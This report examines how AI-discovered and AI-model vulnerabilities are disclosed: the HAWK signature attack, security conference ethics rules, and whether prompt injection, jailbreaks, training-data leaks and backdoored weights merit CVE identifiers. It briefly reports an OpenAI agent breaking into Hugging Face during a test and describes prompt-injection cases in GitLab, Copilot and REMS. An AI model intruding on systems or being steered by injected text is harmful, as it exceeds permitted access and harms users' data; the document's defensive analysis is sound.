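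Outside closed test systems, they want a person to supervise the agent. They acknowledge that supervision prevents accidents but not crime, since a criminal can approve each step.

Their advice to companies that make models is harder to apply. They generally favour open weights, but recommend keeping models with offensive hacking abilities closed and checking the identity of anyone who uses them. They note that Claude Mythos Preview became very good at hacking without specific training for it. If strong general models tend to gain this ability, the exception could cover most models people would want to download.

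Restricted access can also hurt defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with an Anthropic model. The model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked their requests, so they used an open-weight model instead. Offering attack code only on request creates a similar problem, because a defender in the middle of an incident may not have time to apply.

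### Two cryptography disclosures in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had to make these choices in 2026, after their models found weaknesses in cryptography. The first case concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which NIST was considering as a US standard.

Claude Mythos Preview, working with an Anthropic researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full method with demonstration code and announced the result on NIST's public mailing list.

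HAWK's designers helped check the attack (The Hacker News, 2026), then withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*). Full release was easy to justify because nobody was using HAWK to protect real data. NIST runs the competition to find such flaws before adoption, and withdrawing a candidate fully fixes the problem. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that AI had become good at this work at the best possible time, because experts were still choosing the new standards.

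In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. A partial answer came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

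Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They planned to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

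Withholding the method was reasonable by Shevlane and Dafoe's questions. The companies say the new standards don't share these weaknesses, so a solution exists, but organisations need a long time to install it. They don't need to understand the attack to do so. Publishing the method would therefore have let attackers use it well before most defenders had finished installing the solution.

Withholding the names of the affected algorithms, as both the government and the companies did, is harder to justify. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts trying to guess them, partly from the list of methods that the NSA told operators to remove. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush the change and break important systems. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports experts saying there was no evidence that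 AI had cracked modern encryption, though outsiders could judge only from what was public.

By contrast, on 30 November Anthropic had openly published other AI-generated results about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Because these results were public, outside cryptographers could examine them, and within days they concluded that the results didn't threaten cryptography in use.

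Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the secret weaknesses, though he acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could answer. The NSA is an unusual party to consult about disclosure. A software vendor normally wants to remove a flaw, but the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting government systems, so it may also want to use the flaw.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. But it opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries could make similar discoveries and no one can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

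Her distinction is useful, but if adversaries are likely to find the same weaknesses, secrecy can protect people only for a while. She also says that cryptography earns trust by surviving open scrutiny, and outside experts can't scrutinise a result they haven't seen. Both points favour a fixed date for publishing at least the affected algorithms, even if the method stays private for longer, but the joint statement doesn't give one.

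## What do conferences require of attack papers?

Security conferences can refuse to publish an attack if its authors haven't dealt with the harm it might cause. This gives reviewers some influence over whom researchers warn and what they release, although usually only after the experiments are over. All four leading security conferences had ethics rules for 2026. They differed most on whether every paper needs a written ethics analysis and when authors must tell the vendor about the attack.

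### The principles behind the rules

Many of the rules draw on the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It followed a dispute among network researchers over whether they could ethically infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The report has four principles. Beneficence means doing as much good and as little harm as possible. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, usually by asking for informed consent. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Respect for law and public interest includes obeying the law and being open about methods.

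Conferences were slow to address research ethics. Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from four conferences and found that USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. IEEE S&P was the first of the four to refer to the Menlo Report, in 2022. Some of the researchers they interviewed found the report hard to act on and too concerned with the problems of its time.

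The principles can also conflict. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) uses invented dilemmas to show that two respectable ethical theories can support opposite actions. In one dilemma, which Lent and colleagues summarise, researchers find a vulnerability in a medical device implanted in many patients. The manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody services the device. The researchers must decide whether to tell the public.

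Kohno and colleagues use a version of consequentialism that judges an act by its effect on everyone's total well-being. On this view, keeping the flaw secret looks better if patients can do nothing about it, because a warning may only frighten them. A deontologist, who judges an act by duties and rights, would say the researchers should publish even if the news makes people unhappy, because patients have a right to know about a danger inside their own bodies and to decide what to do about it.

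The consequentialist answer depends on facts that the researchers could look into. If attackers would probably find the flaw anyway, or if surgeons could replace the device, a warning might save lives and both theories would favour it. A team can make progress on some disagreements about disclosure by finding out such facts before arguing about principles, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

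### What the four conferences asked for in 2026

USENIX Security had the most detailed rules. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) requires an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". By default, authors must list everyone the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team. They must then describe the possible harms, what they did to reduce them and which harms remain. Finally, they must explain their decision to do the research and, separately, their decision to publish it. The distinction matters because, as *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) says, both conducting and publishing research can cause harm. For example, an experiment might disrupt a service, and a paper might give criminals a new method.

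USENIX also doesn't let authors justify their work by relying on an earlier paper that did the same thing, or on approval from their university's ethics board, which may know little about computer security. Researchers who test a live service, including an interface to a company's private model, must consider the cost to the company and the effect on its other users. They must also weigh the risks before breaking the terms of service, though they may leave the details out of the paper.

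The other conferences ask for less. IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* requires an ethics section in every paper, but authors who see no ethical issue can write "None". ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires the section only for work that raises ethical concerns, such as the analysis of real vulnerabilities, and authors should follow USENIX's policy for the details. NDSS makes the section optional but expects authors to anticipate and address harm from the research and its publication.

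| Rule for 2026 | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | Required | Required, but can say "None" | Conditional on ethical concerns | Optional |
| Stakeholder analysis | Required, or a justified alternative | Absent | Conditional, through USENIX's policy | Absent |
| Account of mitigation | Required, with remaining harms | Conditional, for vulnerabilities and personal data | Conditional on ethical concerns | Conditional on possible harm |
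| Telling the vendor | Required before submission, unless justified | Required by the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | Conditional, through USENIX's policy | Conditional: a report or a plan for high-impact flaws |
| Sharing code and data | Required, or explained | Encouraged | Required, or explained | Encouraged |
| Threat model for attacks on machine learning | Required | Absent | Required, or a justified exception | Absent |
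| Rejection over ethics | Possible, even without review | Possible | Possible, even without review | Possible, whatever the scientific merit |

The threat model rule addresses the old complaint that attack papers assume implausible attackers. USENIX and ACM CCS both ask authors to describe the attacker, the part of the system under attack, how widely the attack applies and how practical it is. ACM CCS also excludes papers that only present "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes". A list of prompts that got past one chatbot's safeguards would probably be excluded, although the chatbot's developer might still want to see it.

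### How long does the vendor get?

USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it. Reviewers may reject a paper if its authors told nobody before submitting it and have no convincing argument that waiting was better for users. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened.

IEEE S&P recommends telling the vendor before submission but allows authors to wait until the rebuttal, when they answer the reviewers' criticisms. In the second round for 2026, rebuttals were due on 17 February and final versions on 17 April, and publication was to follow immediately. Authors who waited until the rebuttal deadline could therefore have given the vendor only about two months, compared with the 90 days Google's Project Zero normally allows.

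Waiting can also put a reviewer in an awkward position. In another of Kohno and colleagues' dilemmas, a reviewer who works for a software company reads an anonymous paper about a severe flaw in the company's product. Telling the company could protect its customers but would betray the authors' confidence. Lent and colleagues suggest that the authors might have prevented the problem by planning from the start to tell the vendor. This case is a good argument for USENIX's earlier deadline.

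Authors can also give vendors more time by asking USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the first day of the conference, which in 2026 was 12 August. For first-round papers, with final versions due in January, this could add several months. But USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS all allow authors to post a preprint during review, so holding back the official version keeps a flaw private only if the authors haven't already published it.

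The rules are less clear about attacks on AI models. IEEE S&P applies its disclosure policy to software flaws, hardware weaknesses and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems". That could reasonably include a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot. However, many AI companies don't count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, so an author could argue that there was nothing to disclose. Happe and Cito want authors to report bypassed safeguards to the model's provider, as well as ordinary vulnerabilities. A conference could settle the question by adding this requirement to its rules.

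### Sharing the code and limiting the harm

A conference may ask authors both to limit harm and to publish everything needed to check their results, which for an attack paper often includes the attack code.

USENIX requires a second appendix, "Open Science", that lists the code and data reviewers need and where to find them. Authors who withhold something must explain why. One acceptable reason is to prevent misuse of an attack "before defenses are deployed". USENIX also accepts ethical concerns about releasing working exploits for unknown flaws, but still expects authors to share the rest of their material. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX Security can drop a paper if its authors don't comply, even after reviewers have conditionally accepted it.

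The exception is easier to apply to a hosted service than to an open-weight model, whose old copies may never receive a defence. USENIX doesn't specify how long authors may withhold code in that case.

USENIX also makes acceptance conditional on anything the authors provided at submission staying public. Read literally, this would prevent a team that wants to keep dangerous code private from showing it to reviewers in confidence, so reviewers would find it harder to check the attack.

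ACM CCS handles this better by requiring reviewers to keep code as confidential as the paper and letting authors who can't share everything provide a partial, synthetic or redacted version. For example, a team that had bypassed a chatbot's safeguards could share its scoring program and replace the most dangerous prompts with harmless ones. Reviewers could then check the method, but not whether the original prompts had worked.

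IEEE S&P and NDSS encourage authors to share code but don't require it. This puts less pressure on a team to release something dangerous. The team also needn't give a reason for withholding code, so readers may not know whether the authors were worried that criminals would use it or just hadn't cleaned it up.

### Attack papers that go elsewhere

Much offensive machine learning research falls outside these rules. USENIX and ACM CCS reject machine learning papers that offer little to security researchers, and NDSS may reject those whose main contribution is to AI. Such papers often go to machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, or to the ACL's conferences on language processing.

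In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of broader impact, then replaced it with a checklist the following year. Several of the security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar, with standard questions and some space for explanation. A checklist would make required items harder to forget, but researchers might tick a box without working out who could be harmed.

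Lent and colleagues note that major language processing conferences expect authors to follow the ACM Code of Ethics. The code is too general to settle every case, so researchers often have to rely on their own judgement. The conferences had also introduced peer review measures to improve research practice, but Lent and colleagues concluded that researchers hadn't widely adopted norms such as minimising harm and disclosing responsibly.

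### Do the rules change what researchers do?

Researchers write about ethics more than they used to. Hantke and colleagues found ethics-related terms in 22.3% of papers at the four security conferences in 2024, compared with almost none in the late 2000s. The share was highest at USENIX Security (28.3%) and lowest at ACM CCS (16.5%). None of the four had yet made an ethics section compulsory, so these figures don't measure the effect of requiring one.

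Most of the many rejections at USENIX Security in 2025 were of papers that lacked the new section, so they don't show that the conference was stopping unethical research. The best-known dispute over the ethics of a security paper, "Hypocrite Commits", didn't involve machine learning. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux project without its consent, and IEEE S&P accepted their paper for 2021. Linux developers objected, and nine of the 20 people Hantke's team interviewed named the case as a reason conferences had become more concerned with ethics.

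USENIX Security and IEEE S&P set up research ethics committees in 2022. A committee usually sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it, and it can recommend rejection but not impose it. Some interviewees worried that reviewers focused on technical details would miss ethical problems, and one suggested that committees also check a random sample.

Rejection may not keep a paper from being published. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four conferences had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Other interviewees thought this hardly mattered, because a paper in a lesser venue does little for a researcher's career. That argument is weak if the second venue is just as prestigious, or if criminals can read the preprint.

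More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One said of writing for USENIX Security in 2025, "I thought more about ethics than I did for any other conference". But two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. People who agree to be interviewed about ethics probably care about it more than most, so copying may be more common than these interviews suggest. The study recommends compulsory ethics sections with clearly defined exceptions, though its lead author conducted the interviews. Another author, Ben Stock, co-chaired USENIX Security in 2026.

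Happe and Cito predict that rules requiring documentation will do little more than produce paperwork. A researcher can test a hacking agent in an isolated laboratory, which usually requires no ethics review, and use only known attacks, which leaves no new vulnerability to disclose. The researcher can then list who might be harmed, publish the agent and still comply with most of the rules. Happe and Cito think conferences should ask researchers what concrete steps will prevent misuse and what harm they are prepared to accept.

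They see a precedent in Ashurst and colleagues' 2022 study of NeurIPS broader-impact statements. They conclude from it that a norm alone doesn't make authors deal with harm. The comparison is useful but limited, because those statements covered machine learning research of every kind, most of which involves no vendor to warn or exploit to withhold. Attack papers more often give authors specific steps like these to take.

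In Happe and Cito's audit, authors who acknowledged dual use were more likely to offer defenders at least general advice or take some other measure (52%, compared with 9% of other authors). For concrete measures alone, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Even the first result doesn't show that writing about harm leads researchers to reduce it, since careful researchers may do both.

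Their prediction also seems too pessimistic about USENIX, which already requires authors to describe their mitigations and any remaining harm. Authors can still admit that they did nothing, but reviewers can then object. In Hantke and colleagues' interviews, people pointed out that reviewers can often get authors to fix a missing disclosure during the rebuttal, whereas nobody can undo the mistreatment of people in an experiment. A written analysis is therefore especially useful for attack papers, because a reviewer who notices that nobody told the vendor may still be able to get this fixed before the attack is public, provided there is no preprint. USENIX also keeps the appendix in the published paper, so other researchers can judge the decision later.

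In its 2027 call for papers, USENIX wants authors to address ethical questions before they begin the research. Reviewers can't easily enforce this, because they don't see the ethical analysis until the paper is written.

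## Can a weakness in an AI model be given a CVE identifier?

The CVE Program's rules don't exclude weaknesses in AI models, and a few such weaknesses have identifiers. Most AI-related identifiers, however, are for the software around a model. A vendor's customers often learn about a vulnerability from its CVE record, which is most useful when it lists the versions to stop using and what to install instead. For many weaknesses in models, no better version is available.

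Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of those were traditional vulnerabilities in AI products. The other third amounts to around 670 records in almost five years, though the exact number depends on how well the agents sorted them.

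### One flaw in nearly every classifier

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. They worked at the institute that runs the CERT Coordination Center, which can assign CVE identifiers. Their first example came from VU#425163, a 2020 note in which the centre warned that attackers could force wrong answers from any classifier trained by gradient descent. This method adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors, and developers use it to train nearly all neural networks. The note has the centre's own number but no CVE identifier.

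Spring and colleagues considered how the flaw would be handled at six stages of vulnerability management: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. Discovery would hardly change, except that the people who wrote more than 1,900 papers on attacking and defending models would count as vulnerability researchers.

An analyst would first have trouble at intake, when rating the flaw's severity. The usual scoring system, CVSS, is based on the reasonable worst case. People use gradient descent in products of every kind, so the worst case could be a self-driving car crash, and Spring and colleagues arrived at the maximum score of 10.0. A company that used a similar classifier to sort holiday photographs would get the same score. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was at fault, since people also complain that it works badly for medical devices and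 industrial machinery.

If a flaw in a training algorithm were given a CVE identifier, analysts would have to find out which products had the flaw. Vendors rarely reveal which algorithm they use, and some may regard it as a trade secret. Scanning tools detect software versions, not training methods, so a security team could own a vulnerable system without ever connecting it to the identifier. A coordinator would have nobody in particular to warn, and researchers would already have discussed the flaw in public for years.

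At the response stage there would be no patch, yet many organisations require their staff to promptly fix any vulnerability with a CVE identifier. When US rules tell federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE identifiers. An identifier for VU#425163 could therefore create a duty that organisations could meet only by switching systems off. Spring and colleagues thought an identifier could still have some benefit, because system owners might discover that they had taken on more risk than they realised, and then add protections around the system or decide that they didn't need the system.

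They also checked the flaw against the CVE rules of the time and found that it seemed to qualify. Under those rules, a shared method with no secure use got a single identifier covering every product that relied on it, and nobody knew a secure way to train a classifier by gradient descent. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm, already had its own CVE identifier. But unlike MD5, whose specification is maintained by a standards body, gradient descent has no owner.

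Several of the researchers and the centre's analysts thought VU#425163 belonged in CWE, the catalogue of weakness types, rather than in CVE. CWE already had an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle deliberately altered inputs badly. Spring and colleagues left the question open. The CVE Program has since rewritten its rules, which now describe a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product. The new wording supports the analysts' view, because VU#425163 describes a weakness without naming an instance of it.

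### A shirt, a phone and an email filter

Spring and colleagues then considered giving identifiers to trained models instead of algorithms. A trained model is a file with a definite version, and people may keep using it for years. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that researchers had designed to hide the wearer from two well-known person detectors. Anyone could download trained copies of both detectors, and one had been available since 2016. Spring and colleagues called their imaginary identifier "CVE-tee".

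An identifier for a particular model and threat allows more useful advice. For VU#425163, the centre could recommend only general precautions. For the T-shirt, a security team could protect the building without repairing the model, either by making everyone on the site wear a uniform or by switching to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared pictures. To fool the infrared detector, an attacker would need clothing that gave off heat in the right pattern, which is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

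The scheme also has drawbacks. Every trained model then available was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every new model would have an open CVE from the day it was released. Other programmers had rebuilt the same detectors in several frameworks, and someone would have to decide which copies were similar enough to share an identifier. Researchers might also stop sharing their models if they thought a CVE would harm their reputation. Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred extra identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. That is probably an underestimate now that so many more people publish models, and the CVE system is already struggling with its ordinary workload.

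At least one weakness with a CVE identifier was probably fixed by improving a model. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when it recognises the owner's face, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple didn't release details, so outsiders can't tell how the new models differed. Even so, iPhone owners could install an update and know that it dealt with the problem, which is most of what a CVE record is for.

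Another early identifier, CVE-2019-20634, covers a vulnerability in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter. The filter put its scores in the headers of messages it had checked. Outsiders could collect those scores, train a copy of the model on them (model extraction), and use the copy to learn what kind of message the real filter would let through (evasion).

A CVE record suits the filter better than it suits VU#425163, mainly because the filter exposes its scores. A vendor can fix that leak by hiding the scores from outsiders. The model would still misjudge some messages, but an attacker would find it harder to discover which ones.

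### Repairs that are expensive, partial or personal

Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, show how hard it can be to repair a model when there is no faulty line of code to correct. They describe a competition to make image classifiers resist altered pictures. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Attackers could still fool it more than half the time. A vendor could hardly tell customers that this version was fixed, and many would prefer the old one.

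Cost can also stop a vendor from trying to fix a weakness. OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify correcting the training data and retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. A repair can also make something else worse. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from an image classifier but easier to make the classifier detect a tank where there is none.

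Spring and colleagues worried about weaknesses that nearly all models share. Lohn and Hoffman point out that a weakness can also affect only one user. A phone that keeps adjusting its face recognition to its owner may come to accept a false face that no other phone would. Vendors normally list version numbers to tell customers whether they are affected. Such a list would include everything if every model had the weakness, and it could not identify a single affected phone.

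Lohn and Hoffman conclude that people who disclose weaknesses in machine learning should address users as well as vendors, because users may have to protect themselves. A CVE record could help them even without a patch, and the current rules already call for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign identifiers when no fix exists. Governments may not always favour disclosure. The UK had a policy of not disclosing flaws in software that was "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw would achieve nothing. Lohn and Hoffman warn that applying the same reasoning to machine learning could leave many people unaware of the risks they were taking.

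They also wanted disclosures to include working attack code more often, so that people with customised models could test them. They thought this fairly safe because attacks on machine learning seldom worked well outside the laboratory. A pattern painted on a missile launcher, for example, fails if the camera recognises the launcher in a single frame. Customised models need testing as much as ever, but the view that releasing attack code is fairly safe dates from March 2022, before ChatGPT. An attacker who only has to write a sentence in plain English faces fewer of these practical difficulties.

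### NVIDIA's case for leaving models out

NVIDIA makes the clearest argument against identifiers for models in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three groups. Some are really vulnerabilities in the software that loads or serves the model. Others are supply chain problems, such as someone tampering with the weights (the model's parameters) before a customer downloads them. The rest are statistical properties of models, such as memorising data or misreading altered inputs.

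NVIDIA proposes two questions for any new case: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it or extract its training data, so assigning an identifier would only restate that models are open to a known kind of attack.

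NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field such as a website's search box. The database runs the commands as designed. The fault lies with the website, which should have kept the visitor's text separate from its own commands. By the same reasoning, if someone manipulates a model through an application, any CVE should go to the application.

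This comparison works well for access and output, because an application that lets anyone send unlimited queries, or returns more detail than its users need, has a fault that its maker can correct. It works less well for prompt injection. A website's programmer can mark a visitor's text as data so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate data from commands, so the application's maker can't remove the cause, which is in the model.

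NVIDIA also describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". The CVE Program's own rules are less strict and allow an identifier even for a product that will never receive another update. When NVIDIA calls the leaking of training data expected behaviour, it is describing what training tends to produce, even though developers don't intend their chatbots to recite strangers' telephone numbers.

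Its second question is more useful because it is about what the reader of a record could do. But the answer for a model isn't always no. An attack may work far more often on one version of a model than on another, and a company deciding whether to upgrade needs to know that. An identifier tied to the older version would give the company's suppliers and security staff a common name for the problem. Spring and colleagues' experiment with trained models supports this, as does the Face ID record.

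*No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, makes a broader case for identifiers. It argues that defenders find it harder to write detection rules or set deadlines for repairs if every researcher describes a data poisoning technique differently. This is a good argument for agreed names, but a technique that works on many models needs an entry in a catalogue of weakness types. A CVE identifier would be useful only once the technique had affected a particular model.

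NVIDIA has an interest in the answer because it releases AI models, and its proposal would keep most weaknesses in them out of the CVE list. However, the proposal doesn't serve its interests in every respect, because NVIDIA also makes software for running models, and weaknesses in that software would still receive identifiers.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for models that someone has deliberately backdoored by poisoning their training data. The poisoned weights are a specific file that differs from a clean copy, and everyone who has that file has the same problem. NVIDIA still thinks that checking where a file came from will often deal with this better than a CVE.

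### The playbook and the entry for prompt injection

The CVE Program formed a working group on AI in August 2024. That December, a member of the CVE Board (2024), which oversees the programme, warned that outside organisations might decide the scope of CVEs for AI if the programme didn't. The working group surveyed people on which AI cases deserved an identifier, and the CVE Program (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed". By the end of April 2025, the group had a first draft of a playbook and a proposal to tag CVE records that involve AI.

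The CVE Board (2025) discussed the draft playbook on 1 October. The playbook was meant to help organisations that release products containing AI decide when a vulnerability should get a CVE identifier, and it concentrated on unsafe model loading and prompt injection. The working group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The Board hadn't decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it wanted a more precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits.

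The programme doesn't appear to have published the playbook since. The CVE Board's (2026) discussion of AI in August was about the pilot that lets AI companies assign identifiers to flaws their models find in other people's software. Each CNA still has to work out how the general rules apply to weaknesses in models.

Progress on weakness types has been quicker. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the language model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from other text. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024. It falls under the older entry for command injection, in which a program treats someone's input as a command.

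The entry covers how a product assembles its prompts, so it doesn't include everything that people call prompt injection. Its guidance suggests that a different entry may fit better if the product took text from a source it should never have trusted, as can happen when an assistant reads a stranger's web page. The entry doesn't cover every safeguard bypass either, because someone who disguises a forbidden question may get a chatbot to answer it even if the product assembled its prompt correctly.

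By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427. One, in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, concerns GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to read a private discussion. The record lists three ranges of affected versions and the release that ends each range, so an administrator can handle the flaw like any other in GitLab.

Another record, from November 2026, covers the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix up to version 2.52.0. The developers fixed the problem in version 2.53.0 with a code change, which the record links to, and nobody had to retrain a language model. The record also cites a second weakness type, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data, which fills the gap that CWE-1427's guidance points out.

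A third record shows how much depends on who makes the decision. REMS, a monitoring product from the company OpsTree, includes a chat assistant that a signed-in user could persuade to reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, gave this weakness an identifier in November 2026. In January, Microsoft had closed reports about similar leaks from Copilot as outside its criteria, and Anthropic publishes its hidden instructions anyway. The CVE rules allow such differences, because a leak may breach one product's security policy and not another's. But someone comparing REMS and Copilot by their CVE records would conclude that only REMS had this kind of vulnerability.

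### Seven cases

Whether an identifier makes sense depends on several things that the arguments above tend to run together. The table asks about each one separately.

| Case | Is there a versioned product? | Does it breach a security property? | Is there a specific fix? | Would an identifier be useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model loading | Yes, the loading software | Yes, an attacker's code can run on the user's computer | Yes, a new release or a safer file format | Yes, to find and update old copies |
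| Prompt injection in an application (CVE-2025-32711) | Yes, but the vendor hosts it | Yes, confidentiality | Yes for this route, not for prompt injection in general | Somewhat, as a public record |
| Email filter (CVE-2019-20634) | Yes | Yes, the filter leaks scores and lets messages through | Partly, by hiding the scores | Yes, customers can ask what changed |
| General adversarial weakness (VU#425163) | No | In some products | No | Very little; a CWE entry suits it better |
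| Safeguard bypass | Yes, if the report names the model version | Disputed | Seldom, beyond blocking known prompts | For severe, repeatable cases |
| Recovered training data | Yes, if the report names the model version | Yes, confidentiality | A filter quickly, retraining slowly | If a cleaner version exists |
| Backdoored weights | Yes, an exact file | Yes, integrity | Yes, replace the file | Yes, to find copies |

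Unsafe loading is the easy case, and even NVIDIA wants CVE identifiers for it. A framework's developers can release a fixed version, and a scanner can find computers that still have the old one.

CVE-2025-32711 is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An outsider could send text that made it leak information. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Since June 2024, Microsoft has issued CVEs for vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers don't have to act. Google later adopted a similar practice, so hosting a model isn't in itself a reason to refuse an identifier. A CVE record lets customers ask whether anyone used the flaw against them before the repair.

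Safeguard bypasses are harder to give a CVE identifier, because the CVE definition requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may endanger many people without exposing anyone's data or damaging any system. The definition also mentions security policies, but it still requires this harm, so treating the developer's rules about forbidden answers as a security policy would not be enough to make a bypass qualify.

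As the CNA for its own products, OpenAI decides first whether a bypass of one of its models gets a CVE identifier, and its policy excludes bypasses. A finder who had already published one could appeal the refusal to the supervising Root, which might well agree with OpenAI. The policy also covers only vulnerabilities found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so a weakness that its own staff find during routine testing may never have a public record.

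A CVE identifier seems most defensible for a bypass that works reliably on a named version, causes serious harm and no longer works on the next version. Companies that run the old version would then have a reason to upgrade. With an open-weight model, attackers would keep using the old version.

Whether a CVE identifier suits a model that reveals its training data depends on who holds the model. When Nasr and colleagues extracted memorised text from ChatGPT, customers couldn't choose between versions of the same model, so a version number would have been little use to them. But if a hospital had downloaded an open-weight model, and the developer learned that it could reveal patients' records and released a retrained one, an identifier would help the hospital find and delete the old file. Most large models memorise something, though, and giving each of them an identifier for that reason alone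 would repeat the problem with VU#425163.

Backdoored weights fit the CVE system well, because a cryptographic fingerprint identifies the exact file and the remedy is to stop using it. But if someone trains the model further and publishes the result, the new file has a different fingerprint and may keep the backdoor. There may also be no vendor to warn, because the person who published the file could be the attacker. In that case the finder should report the backdoor to the website that hosts the file.

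### How many tries show that a repair worked?

Even a weakness with a named version and a proposed fix may not fit a CVE record, because many attacks on models work only some of the time. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. A vendor who tries the attack ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report because it couldn't reproduce the problem. An attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

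Testing a repair is just as awkward. If the vendor changes the model and then sees no successes in 100 attempts, the repair looks convincing, but the same result would occur about 13% of the time if the change had done nothing. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the vendor needs about 300 attempts without a single success. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of failing n times in a row, and that chance first falls to 5% or less at n = 299.

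An attack success rate of 1% may still be too high, because an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the rate from 2% to 1% helps, but it doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who keeps trying.

A CVE record has no good way to show that a new version of a model is less vulnerable but still not fixed. It can mark a version as affected, unaffected or unknown. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix lists 53 versions as affected and one as unaffected, which makes sense for a change in a program's code. If a new version of a model cut an attack's success rate from 2% to 1%, its developer could call it affected, but customers would then see no reason to upgrade. Calling it unaffected would be worse, because customers might stop taking precautions.

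Spring and colleagues suggested a partial answer when they applied the CVE rules to classifiers. A product's security policy could set an acceptable error rate, and an attack that pushed errors above that rate would violate the policy. A vendor could likewise announce a maximum success rate for attacks and count any version that exceeded it as affected. Spring and colleagues warned that security analysts find such policies hard to reason about. Whether a version counted as affected would also depend heavily on the chosen limit, which the vendor would have an incentive to set high.

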